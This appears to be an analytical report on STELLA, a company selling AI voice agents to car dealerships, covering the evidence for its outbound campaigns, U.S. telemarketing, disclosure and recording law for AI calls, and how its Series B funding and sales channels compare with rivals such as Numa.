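Solera's *Vehicle Recovery*, a similar product, searches a dealership's DMS, sales records and website data for people such as service customers who have not visited for over a year or whose maintenance is overdue. It then sends them automated campaigns. STELLA AI's *Purpose Built to Drive Dealer Revenue*, an offer to Nissan dealers, describes comparable steps for sales inquiries. The dealership has the first 24 hours to respond to an inquiry. After that, the software estimates how likely the person is to buy, then chooses when to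 make contact and whether to use voice, text or email. The offer does not mention Catalyst, though the two could easily share technology.

### What AutoPilot's results can show

STELLA has not published results for Catalyst, so the nearest evidence is AutoPilot's three-week pilot, with 127 repair orders and 12 vehicle sales. The Auto Channel reports that most of the repair orders and 10 of the 12 sales came from people who had not done business with the dealership before.

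At the average value of a customer repair order, the 127 orders would have produced about $28,000 to $34,000 in gross profit. That is an upper limit on the service profit the campaign added, because dealerships get new customers every week without a campaign.

The missing comparison group could greatly change the result. Suppose the campaign contacted 5,000 people (the partners did not publish the number). If 0.5% of them would have visited within three weeks anyway, the campaign added 102 orders. If 2% would have, it added only 27, worth about $6,000 to $7,300. The higher rate is plausible for people who were already in the market.

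Catalyst has the same problem, because a customer whose oil change is a month overdue may already be about to book one, and the software will get the credit if it sends a text first. A dealership can check this by not contacting a random part of the list. If it contacts 8,000 people and 6% visit within two months, the campaign appears to have produced 480 visits. But if 4% of the people it didn't contact also visit, the campaign added only 160. This test is easier to run than one for inbound calls, because the software already works from a list.

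### Consent for AI calls

The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* bars anyone from calling a cell phone using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the called person's prior express consent, except in an emergency. A similar ban covers home lines. Both bans apply to the caller, so a customer who phones a dealership and reaches STELLA does not need to have consented in advance.

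The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the TCPA, confirmed in February 2024 that these bans cover AI voices. It reasoned in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that such voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". It also refused to exempt software claimed to be equivalent to a live agent, a claim many vendors make. Nobody who commented on the question opposed the FCC's conclusion.

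The consent a dealership needs depends on the purpose of the call. For an informational call, such as an appointment reminder, spoken or written consent is enough. The FCC has long treated customers who give a business their number as consenting to calls related to the reason they gave it. For a marketing call, FCC rules require a signed agreement, which can be electronic. The agreement must clearly authorize marketing calls to a particular number in an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the dealership can't require customers to sign it to make a purchase.

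Most of Catalyst's uses look like marketing, since their purpose is to sell repairs or cars. Recalls are the most likely exception, because the repair is free to the customer. But a recall call that also offers a discounted oil change would probably count as marketing.

The federal do-not-call rules separately bar businesses from making sales calls to people who have put their numbers on a national registry, whether a person or a machine speaks. A business may still call someone who bought from it in the previous 18 months or inquired in the previous three months, unless that person has asked it to stop. Under the TCPA, however, this exception does not permit a call that the artificial-voice ban prohibits.

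The table shows how the FCC's rules would apply to AI voice calls to a cell phone that is on the registry.

| Situation | Consent to the AI voice | Do-not-call rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer phones the dealership | Not needed | Do not apply |
| Reminder of a booked appointment | Spoken or written | Do not apply |
| Recall notice with no sales offer | Spoken or written | Probably do not apply |
| Service offer, last visit a year ago | Written | Allow the call |
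| Service offer, last visit three years ago | Written | Bar the call without written permission |

A dealership therefore has the weakest legal basis for calling the customers it most wants back. Someone who last visited three years ago may never have signed a suitable consent form, and the business-relationship exception has expired. Calls to people who have never visited are even harder to justify, and those people accounted for most of AutoPilot's results. However, they may have given consent elsewhere, and much of that campaign used texts and email, so the results do not suggest that the partners broke any rule.

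A customer can withdraw consent by any reasonable means, and the business then has up to ten business days to stop calling. A voice agent therefore has to recognize a request to stop, however the customer words it, and record it where every other calling tool can access it. If the customer gives up the number, the consent does not pass to its next owner. A marketing call in an artificial voice must also begin by identifying the business responsible and offer a way to opt out.

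### Do courts still follow the FCC?

Courts now have more freedom to disagree with the FCC. Many used to treat its interpretations as binding in private lawsuits because, under the federal Hobbs Act, direct challenges to FCC orders go to the appeals courts. The Supreme Court rejected that approach 6–3 on 20 June 2025, in a case about faxed advertisements. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, district courts must now interpret the law for themselves, while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's view.

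The ruling on AI voices will probably survive this change because it stays close to the statute's wording. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), a post on a blog about TCPA lawsuits, argues that companies have "no viable legal argument" that an AI voice isn't artificial. The law covers artificial *or* prerecorded voices, so it can apply even when software composes each reply during the call and nothing is prerecorded. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had also described artificial voices as including AI-generated ones in 2023, before the FCC ruled.

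A company might have a slightly better argument about home lines, where the ban covers using an artificial voice "to deliver a message", because it could say that a conversation is not a message. The ban on calls to cell phones does not contain that phrase, and most of a dealership's customers probably give a cell number.

The written-consent rule is more vulnerable because the statute requires only "prior express consent", and the FCC added the writing requirement. A federal court in Maryland rejected the stricter standard in 2026, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, did the same in February 2026 in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*. The customer had given the company his cell number and received prerecorded calls about scheduling a renewal inspection. Those calls closely resemble a dealership's service reminders.

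These decisions could make Catalyst much easier to use in some states. But a dealership elsewhere would take a substantial risk if it stopped collecting written consent, because its local court might still follow the FCC.

#### Text messages

Texts carry less federal risk than AI voice calls. The TCPA's ban on artificial voices doesn't apply to them, and its other technology ban covers only equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. That probably excludes software that selects customers from a dealership's records. The do-not-call rules are therefore the main federal restriction on the software's texts, and courts disagree about whether customers can sue over texts that violate them.

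The Seventh Circuit held in 2026 that people can't sue over text messages under the TCPA's do-not-call provision, because the provision mentions only a "telephone call" and a text is not one. The case, *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, involved marketing texts for home sleep tests that allegedly continued after people replied "STOP", according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”*. Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision Holding That Text Messages* (2026) notes that Congress had added text messages to another part of the same law in 2018 but left this part unchanged.

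In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit had held that a text is a "call" under the artificial-voice and autodialer provisions. It relied on the statute's plain language and did not defer to the FCC, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026). The two decisions do not directly conflict because they concern different provisions, but they interpret "call" differently.

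Holland & Knight (2026) caution that the *Steidinger* decision binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and does not affect claims about artificial voices. State law can also allow claims that the decision bars. Texas, for example, extended its telephone-solicitation law to texts in September 2025 and made it easier for consumers to sue.

### What an unlawful campaign could cost

Someone who receives an unlawful AI call can claim $500, or their actual loss if that is greater. A court can triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. A dealership that made 1,000 unlawful calls would face claims of $500,000 to $1.5 million. Lawyers can combine the claims in a class action, which makes it worthwhile to sue over calls that did each person little harm.

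Do-not-call claims are somewhat easier to defend against. The plaintiff must have received more than one call within 12 months, and the award is *up to* $500 before any tripling. A business can also avoid liability by showing that it had set up reasonable procedures to prevent such calls. The TCPA has no equivalent defense for calls in an artificial voice.

These sums are large compared with what a service call earns. If 5% of calls led to repair orders the dealership would not otherwise have had, each call would earn, on average, about $11 to $13.50 in gross profit. One $500 award would cancel the profit from about 40 calls. Many people who receive unlawful calls never sue, but a dealership that can't show consent for a whole list could lose far more than the campaign earned.

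A company that advertises automated calling may also be easy to sue. *DENIED!* (Iryna, 2026) describes a suit against Abstrakt Marketing Group, which promoted "voicemail drops", prerecorded messages that software leaves when nobody answers. The court refused to dismiss the claim because the allegations were enough to suggest that the company had used prerecorded technology. The decision did not establish that Abstrakt broke the law. A voice agent that leaves a message on an unanswered phone would raise a similar question.

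#### Would the dealership or STELLA pay?

Either the dealership or STELLA could be liable for an unlawful call, and a customer could sue both. The TCPA applies to "any person" who makes an unlawful call, and its do-not-call provisions cover calls "by or on behalf of" a business. The FCC decided in 2013 that a seller can also be responsible, under ordinary agency law, for calls that another company makes for it. A dealership that hires STELLA to call its customers therefore can't assume that STELLA bears the legal risk.

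Whether STELLA counts as the caller would depend on how much it controls. In 2015 the FCC said that a software supplier may count as the caller if it takes the steps needed to place the call, or is closely enough involved in placing it. If the customer chooses whom to call, when to call and what to say, the supplier has a good argument that it only provides a tool. The argument is weaker if the supplier's software makes those choices, as STELLA's sales follow-up partly does. Courts can now depart from the FCC on this point too.

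The contract between a dealership and STELLA can decide who ultimately pays, but it can't stop a customer from suing either company. The dealership should check whether the contract requires STELLA to cover the dealership's losses, and which company has to prove that the customer consented. The dealership usually holds the forms its customers signed, while STELLA should have the record of each call.

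### Does the software have to say it is an AI?

Disclosure rules vary by state. In Utah, a business must tell customers they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. Maine's 2025 law goes further by barring a business from using an AI chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly tells the consumer otherwise. The law covers both spoken and written conversations, and seems to apply no matter who starts them.

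California has two narrower rules. Its 2019 bot law prohibits deceiving people about a bot's identity to sell them something, but only online. Since 2025, automated calls that play a prerecorded message have had to include a disclosure if the voice is artificial. It is uncertain whether this second rule covers a conversation that software generates as it goes.

There may eventually be a national rule. In September 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* proposed that callers disclose their use of AI both when they ask for consent and at the start of each call. The commission does not seem to have adopted the proposal. The simplest way for a dealership to comply everywhere is to have the agent introduce itself as an AI on every call. Some customers may hang up, but they would probably be more annoyed to find out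 halfway through.

### Recording suits also affect inbound calls

Recording laws apply no matter who places the call. STELLA's software transcribes calls, according to FordDirect, so dealerships have to consider these laws even if they never use Catalyst. Federal law requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, but several states, including California and Florida, generally require everyone's. California lets people claim $5,000 per violation, so 1,000 unlawfully recorded calls could lead to claims of $5 million.

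Customers in California have begun to sue the companies that supply the AI, arguing that the supplier is an outsider listening to their conversations with the business. Suppliers reply that they are only the business's tool, like a tape recorder. California judges have often considered whether the supplier could use the conversations for its own purposes, such as training its models.

Two federal judges in California let such cases go ahead in 2025. *Ambriz v. Google* concerned Google software that listened to calls between customers and companies such as Verizon and suggested replies to the staff. *Taylor v. ConverseNow* is closer to STELLA's business. A customer phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza and reached a voice agent from ConverseNow, which allegedly recorded the call and used the data to improve its own products. Both decisions came at an early stage, when judges assume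 the customer's allegations are true. Other judges have required evidence that the supplier actually used the data, not just that it could.

STELLA does not appear to have said publicly whether it uses customers' calls to improve its software. If it does, a dealership in California would face more legal risk than if its contract limits STELLA to handling the dealership's calls. Either way, the dealership can reduce the risk by telling every caller at the start of the call, including those transferred from another line, that an outside company's AI is answering and recording it. The announcement has to come before the recording starts.

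## How does the round compare with rivals' funding?

STELLA's $22.1 million is about half of the $45 million that Numa, the rival with the best-documented finances, raised in November 2026. If Numa's round included no converted notes, it brought in about four to six times as much new cash as STELLA's, which probably brought in $7 million to $11 million. STELLA's round also looks fairly small for an AI company's Series B.

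### The rivals and their money

Numa does much the same job as STELLA. It answers calls and texts, books service visits and follows up on sales inquiries. Its founders started in 2017 with a tool that let small businesses receive texts on their landlines, then narrowed their focus to car dealerships. According to Grigera Naón, the company now has about 160 employees, more than 1,500 dealership customers in the US and Canada, and $96 million in total funding.

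Two younger companies have also raised sums close to STELLA's. Toma announced a $17 million Series A led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in June 2025, when more than 100 dealerships used its voice agents, according to TechCrunch's *Toma’s AI voice agents have taken off at car dealerships*. Flai raised a $27 million Series A led by Base10 Partners in October 2026. In a TechCrunch interview excerpted by the jobs site Simplify, Flai's chief executive said the company schedules 50,000 appointments a month. That would equal the bookings of roughly 125 to 170 dealerships at the rate of 300 to 400 a month that STELLA's technology achieved at Vaughan's dealerships and Bayside BMW.

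Impel, which sells a wider range of AI tools to dealers, is harder to compare. The venture firm FM Capital bought more Impel shares in July 2026, but *FM Capital completes follow-on investment with Impel* (Zulovich, 2026) describes the deal as a secondary purchase, which means the money went to existing shareholders and not to Impel. A smaller rival, Silent Partner AI (2026), announced a growth investment from NYO Capital in June.

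| Company | Latest deal | Date | Lead investor | Total raised | Converted notes in the total? | Dealerships claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| STELLA | $22.1M Series B | August 2026 | Maroone USA | About $37–42M | Yes | "Dozens" (2022) |
| Numa | $45M Series C | November 2026 | Blue Cloud Ventures | $96M | None reported | 1,500+ |
| Flai | $27M Series A | October 2026 | Base10 Partners | At least $27M | Possibly | – |
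| Toma | $17M Series A | June 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | $17.6M | Possibly a little | 100+ (2025) |
| Impel | Secondary share purchase | July 2026 | FM Capital | – | – | 8,000+ (with Outsell) |
| Silent Partner AI | Growth investment | June 2026 | NYO Capital | – | – | – |

Dashes mark missing figures. STELLA's total is the estimate of cash raised from its two share sales and the loan it took between them, counting the loan only once.

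Converted notes probably matter much less for the rivals' totals. Y Combinator, a startup program that backed both Toma and Flai, usually invests through an agreement that turns into shares in a later round, much like a note without interest. But Simplify puts Toma's total only $0.6 million above its Series A, so Toma raised little before that round. Numa gave its total as $48 million after its 2024 Series B and $50 million in August 2026, so any loans it included in the later figure were small, though it could have left some out.

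Numa's customer count grew steadily from more than 700 dealerships at the end of 2024 to over 1,000 in October 2025 and 1,300 in August 2026. It then rose faster, to 1,500 by November, but that figure may include some customers of a dealership-software company Numa bought in August.

Numa (2026) said in August that it had handled more than a billion calls, but that total probably includes texts and other messages. Spread over 1,500 dealerships, a billion calls would be about 670,000 each, or more than 700 every working day for three years, far more than a typical dealership could receive. Popa (2026), in *Numa raises $45M to put AI agents to work in car dealerships*, gave the total as a billion "conversations".

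Having dealers as investors is also less unusual than STELLA's announcements might suggest. The dealership group Holman invested in Toma, and Flai's investors include Friedkin Group, Findlay Automotive and Toyota's venture arm. FM Capital's backers include 56 large dealer groups with more than 1,100 locations. STELLA's round differs in that a dealer led it and no conventional venture fund is publicly known to have joined.

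### Is $22.1 million normal for a Series B?

The average Series B reached a record $68 million in early 2026, according to Crunchbase data cited by Pipeline Road (2026). STELLA raised about a third of that. But a few very large deals can pull the average far above what most companies raise. For example, if nine companies raise $25 million each and a tenth raises $455 million, the average is $68 million.

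Venture funding overall has been about as lopsided in 2026. In the first quarter, five companies took 73% of the money that US venture funds invested, according to PitchBook and National Venture Capital Association data reported in GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records*. Small Series B rounds have also become rarer. Crunchbase counted 44 rounds of $1 million to $10 million in 2025, compared with about 150 a year from 2020 to 2023.

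The median, the middle deal when all are ranked by size, is a better guide. The accounting firm Pilot reports that the median Series A was $19.4 million in the first half of 2026, up from $7.5 million in 2020. STELLA's Series B was only about 14% larger than that, though companies usually raise a Series A a year or two before a Series B. The new cash in STELLA's round would have been small even for a Series A.

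AI companies raised larger rounds than other startups at every stage from Series A onward in 2025, according to *State of Private Markets* (Walker, 2026), an analysis for Carta, whose software keeps startups' shareholder records. Their median valuation at Series A was 38% higher. The gap had grown by early 2026, when Carta's median Series A valuation was about $90 million for AI software companies and $55 million for non-AI startups.

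These figures allow a rough estimate of the size of a typical Series B. Pilot says AI companies' valuations rise by an average factor of 2.2 between rounds, which would raise a $90 million valuation to $198 million. *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B* (Walker, 2026) reports that the median software company sold 12% to 13% of its shares in a Series B. On those terms, an AI company would raise about $28 million. The same calculation for a non-AI company, using Pilot's factor of 1.6, gives about $13 million.

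STELLA's headline $22.1 million falls between the two estimates. Both are crude because they combine data from different firms, and companies now raising a Series B mostly priced their Series A when valuations were lower. The true figure for AI companies could easily be a few million dollars above or below $28 million. The higher estimate is the fairer comparison because STELLA sells AI, so its round was probably somewhat smaller than a typical AI company's Series B.

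Numa raised a $32 million Series B in October 2024, co-led by Touring Capital and the Japanese conglomerate Mitsui, according to SiliconANGLE's *Numa raises $32M to develop AI tools for car dealerships* (2024). That was 45% more than STELLA raised almost two years later, in a stronger market.

You can tell little about a company's value from the size of a round. If STELLA had sold the median stake of 12% to 13%, the Series B would have valued it at $170 million to $184 million. If it had sold 25%, which is possible when discounted notes convert, the valuation would be $88 million. Numa's terms are clearer. At a valuation of $500 million, $45 million buys 9% of the company, the median that Walker gives for a Series C.

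#### What the extra money buys

Young software companies spend most of their money on employees. Assuming an employee costs $150,000 a year, $45 million pays for 300 people for a year, and $7 million to $11 million pays for about 47 to 73. Revenue also covers part of the payroll, and STELLA may need fewer people. But STELLA probably has to choose between hiring salespeople and engineers more often than Numa, which can afford to hire both at the same time.

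Numa has also acquired the companies Ficus and SocketTime. In 2024, Impel bought Outsell, a marketing-software company, for more than $100 million in cash, more than twice as much as STELLA has raised in total.

### How each company reaches dealers

Funding does not help a company much if dealers never consider its product. To reach dealers, Numa has relied partly on carmakers' approval programs for software that their franchised dealers may want. Approval can put a supplier in an official catalog, simplify contracts or give dealers a discount, but each dealer still decides whether to buy the product.

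General Motors, FordDirect and Stellantis have all approved Numa, but Popa called these approvals "open doors, not signed customers". More than 240 GM dealerships use Numa. FordDirect, a joint venture between Ford and its dealers, gives access to over 3,000 Ford and Lincoln dealerships, but only about 170 were already using Numa when FordDirect selected it in August 2026 and opened the program to every dealer.

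The Stellantis approval is a listing in the customer-communication section of an internal website for dealers, according to Numa (2025). It covers about 2,600 dealerships in the US and 440 in Canada. If Numa signed another 5% of all Ford and Stellantis dealers, it would gain about 300 customers, a fifth of its current base. That would be a worthwhile gain, but most of Numa's growth has come from elsewhere, and Ford and GM dealers together make up only a little over a quarter of its customers today.

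Carmakers also rarely choose just one supplier. Popa reported that FordDirect had picked Numa "as its AI vendor", but Numa's announcement calls it "a" strategic vendor and quotes FordDirect's chief executive welcoming it to a "lineup". FordDirect chose Impel earlier, after testing it at some Ford dealerships, and was still offering it in mid-2026. It added Podium (2025), which sells an AI assistant that many dealers know as Jerry, with special pricing. FordDirect lists STELLA too, so its approval of Numa mostly removes a disadvantage Numa would have had against these rivals at Ford dealerships.

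Subsidies could matter more than approval. Kenect, another supplier with a Ford partnership, advertises that Ford dealers can recover up to 100% of the cost of its service AI through co-op funds, which carmakers set aside to reimburse approved spending. A dealer who can get one voice agent free has a strong reason to try it first, even if another is slightly better.

#### STELLA's dealers, Reynolds and Solera

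STELLA depends more on its investors and on other software companies. At least 18 dealership groups have backed it, and Reynolds and Reynolds offers STELLA's technology to its customers as Appointment AI. Even if the investor groups averaged 20 dealerships each, together they would have less than a quarter as many as Numa claims.

Solera gives STELLA another way to reach dealers. In January 2024, it launched ServiceAgent AI, which uses STELLA's technology to answer service calls and to book, change or cancel appointments (Solera, 2024). Solera can offer it to dealerships that already buy its other software, such as DealerSocket. ServiceAgent AI's product page also advertises service in English and Spanish.

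Solera also runs a call center for dealerships, which handled 2.2 million inbound and 7 million outbound calls a year at the time of the launch. It promoted the AI as an addition to the call center's live agents. This could prevent many failed transfers, because a caller the software can't help could go to a person whose job is to answer the phone. But Solera has not published how often that happens or how many dealerships use ServiceAgent AI.

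The call center also gives Solera mixed incentives. Each call that STELLA's software completes could save Solera labor, but it might also replace one that a dealership would have paid Solera's staff to take. Solera will probably promote the AI hardest where it brings in new customers.

Selling through a partner is cheaper than building a large sales team, which suits a company with less cash, but the partner normally keeps part of the price and deals with the customer. Solera calls the product "ServiceAgent AI powered by STELLA", so a dealer who likes it will know whose technology it is, which is less likely with Reynolds's Appointment AI.

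### Pressure from larger suppliers and cheaper tools

Companies that already run a dealership's software can add their own AI. Tekion, which makes a DMS, introduced four additions to its suite of AI agents in June 2026 (Zulovich, 2026, *Tekion deploys 4 new additions to agentic AI suite*). A DMS supplier already has the customer records, a contract and a salesperson the dealer knows. It could include a voice agent in a larger package at a price that a specialist would struggle to match. Reynolds could do the same, though it currently uses STELLA for appointment calls.

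Numa is expanding into the suppliers' market. In August it bought SocketTime, which makes software for service scheduling, dispatching work and tracking technicians' time. According to Pulse 2.0's *Numa Acquires SocketTime To Expand AI Operating System For Auto Dealerships*, the software can account for extra repair work as soon as a customer approves it. A phone agent connected to it could avoid offering a slot that the extra work has just filled. STELLA has to get the same information from another company's scheduler.

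New companies can also enter the market much more cheaply than when STELLA started. Vapi, which raised a $50 million Series B in May 2026, is not a direct rival, but it sells developers the basic parts of a voice agent. A startup that wants to compete with STELLA can rent the link between phone lines, speech recognition and a language model instead of building it, and spend its time on the dealership features.

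Toma shows how quickly a new company can grow. Its founders were working on a voice prototype in early 2024, and about 17 months later it had more than 100 dealership customers. Telepathy Labs, already a voice software company, took roughly 15 months after entering car retailing to reach "dozens". According to Y Combinator's *Flai*, Flai's founders visited ten dealerships in a weekend, found their first prospect and signed it a few days later.

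However, fast growth is easier for a company that starts with almost no customers. Lokam.ai, which makes AI agents for dealerships, said in July 2026 that it had grown 45% a month since its launch nine months earlier and had lost no customers (Zulovich, 2026, *Lokam.ai hires new sales director*). At that rate, a business grows 28-fold in nine months, but one that began with three customers would still have only about 85. Many of those customers would also be too new to have faced a yearly renewal.

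### Can a specialist keep its customers?

The best argument for STELLA is that a good voice agent must do more than sound good. It also has to follow each dealership's rules about which jobs need a diagnosis first, when the shuttle runs and who takes calls about parts. STELLA has worked on this since 2021 and connects to many of the systems that dealers use. A newcomer with a fluent demonstration could take months to match those connections, and dealers who have got their booking rules right have little wish to set them up again with another vendor.

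This protects STELLA better against newcomers than against Numa. Numa said that its DMS connections covered 90% of the market by the end of 2024, and it works with Reynolds, CDK, Tekion, PBS, Xtime and Dealer-FX, all of which are also on STELLA's list. Dealers can now expect wide compatibility from any serious supplier.

Knowledge of dealerships could also become easier to copy. In March 2026, Toma launched a tool that learns a dealership's policies from live calls, according to Simplify. The product should improve the longer a dealer uses it, which discourages switching. But the tool should also shorten setup for dealerships switching from another supplier. Flai says that dealers can turn on its software "in an afternoon". If that is true even for simple calls, a dealer can test a replacement without much risk.

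Falling model prices threaten STELLA mainly by lowering the cost of building a rival product, which lets more companies compete for each contract. The saving on each booking matters less, because model fees are already well under a dollar, rivals would save as much as STELLA, and competition might force companies to pass much of the saving on to dealers.

The most serious danger is that STELLA does not control the data it needs. Numa has the same problem, and announced in March that it connects to Tekion through Tekion's partner program (Numa, 2026). Tekion can improve its own agents while deciding what outside agents may read or change. Independent data platforms could weaken that control. QoreAI launched one for dealerships in June, with Lokam.ai as the first AI company to build on it (Overby, 2026, *QoreAI launches unified dealership data platform, adds Lokam.ai as application partner*).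 If such platforms spread, both STELLA and new competitors would depend less on DMS suppliers.

Dealers also have little evidence for choosing one product over another. Numa claimed in 2025 that it adds $1.2 million in profit per dealership each year. That would be nearly a quarter of the average dealership's $5 million gross profit from parts and service, and Numa gave no comparison group. When every supplier makes claims that dealers cannot check, a carmaker's approval, a subsidy or a recommendation from another dealer can easily decide the sale. STELLA's investors help it with recommendations, while Numa has more money to spend on sales.

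The market still has room for both companies. Even if all of Numa's customers were in the US, they would make up about 9% of the country's franchised dealerships. How much STELLA's smaller round matters depends heavily on how many customers the company keeps. A company with 500 dealership customers that loses 10% of them a year needs 50 new ones to stay the same size. If it loses 30%, it needs 150, and most of its sales budget could go on replacing lost customers.
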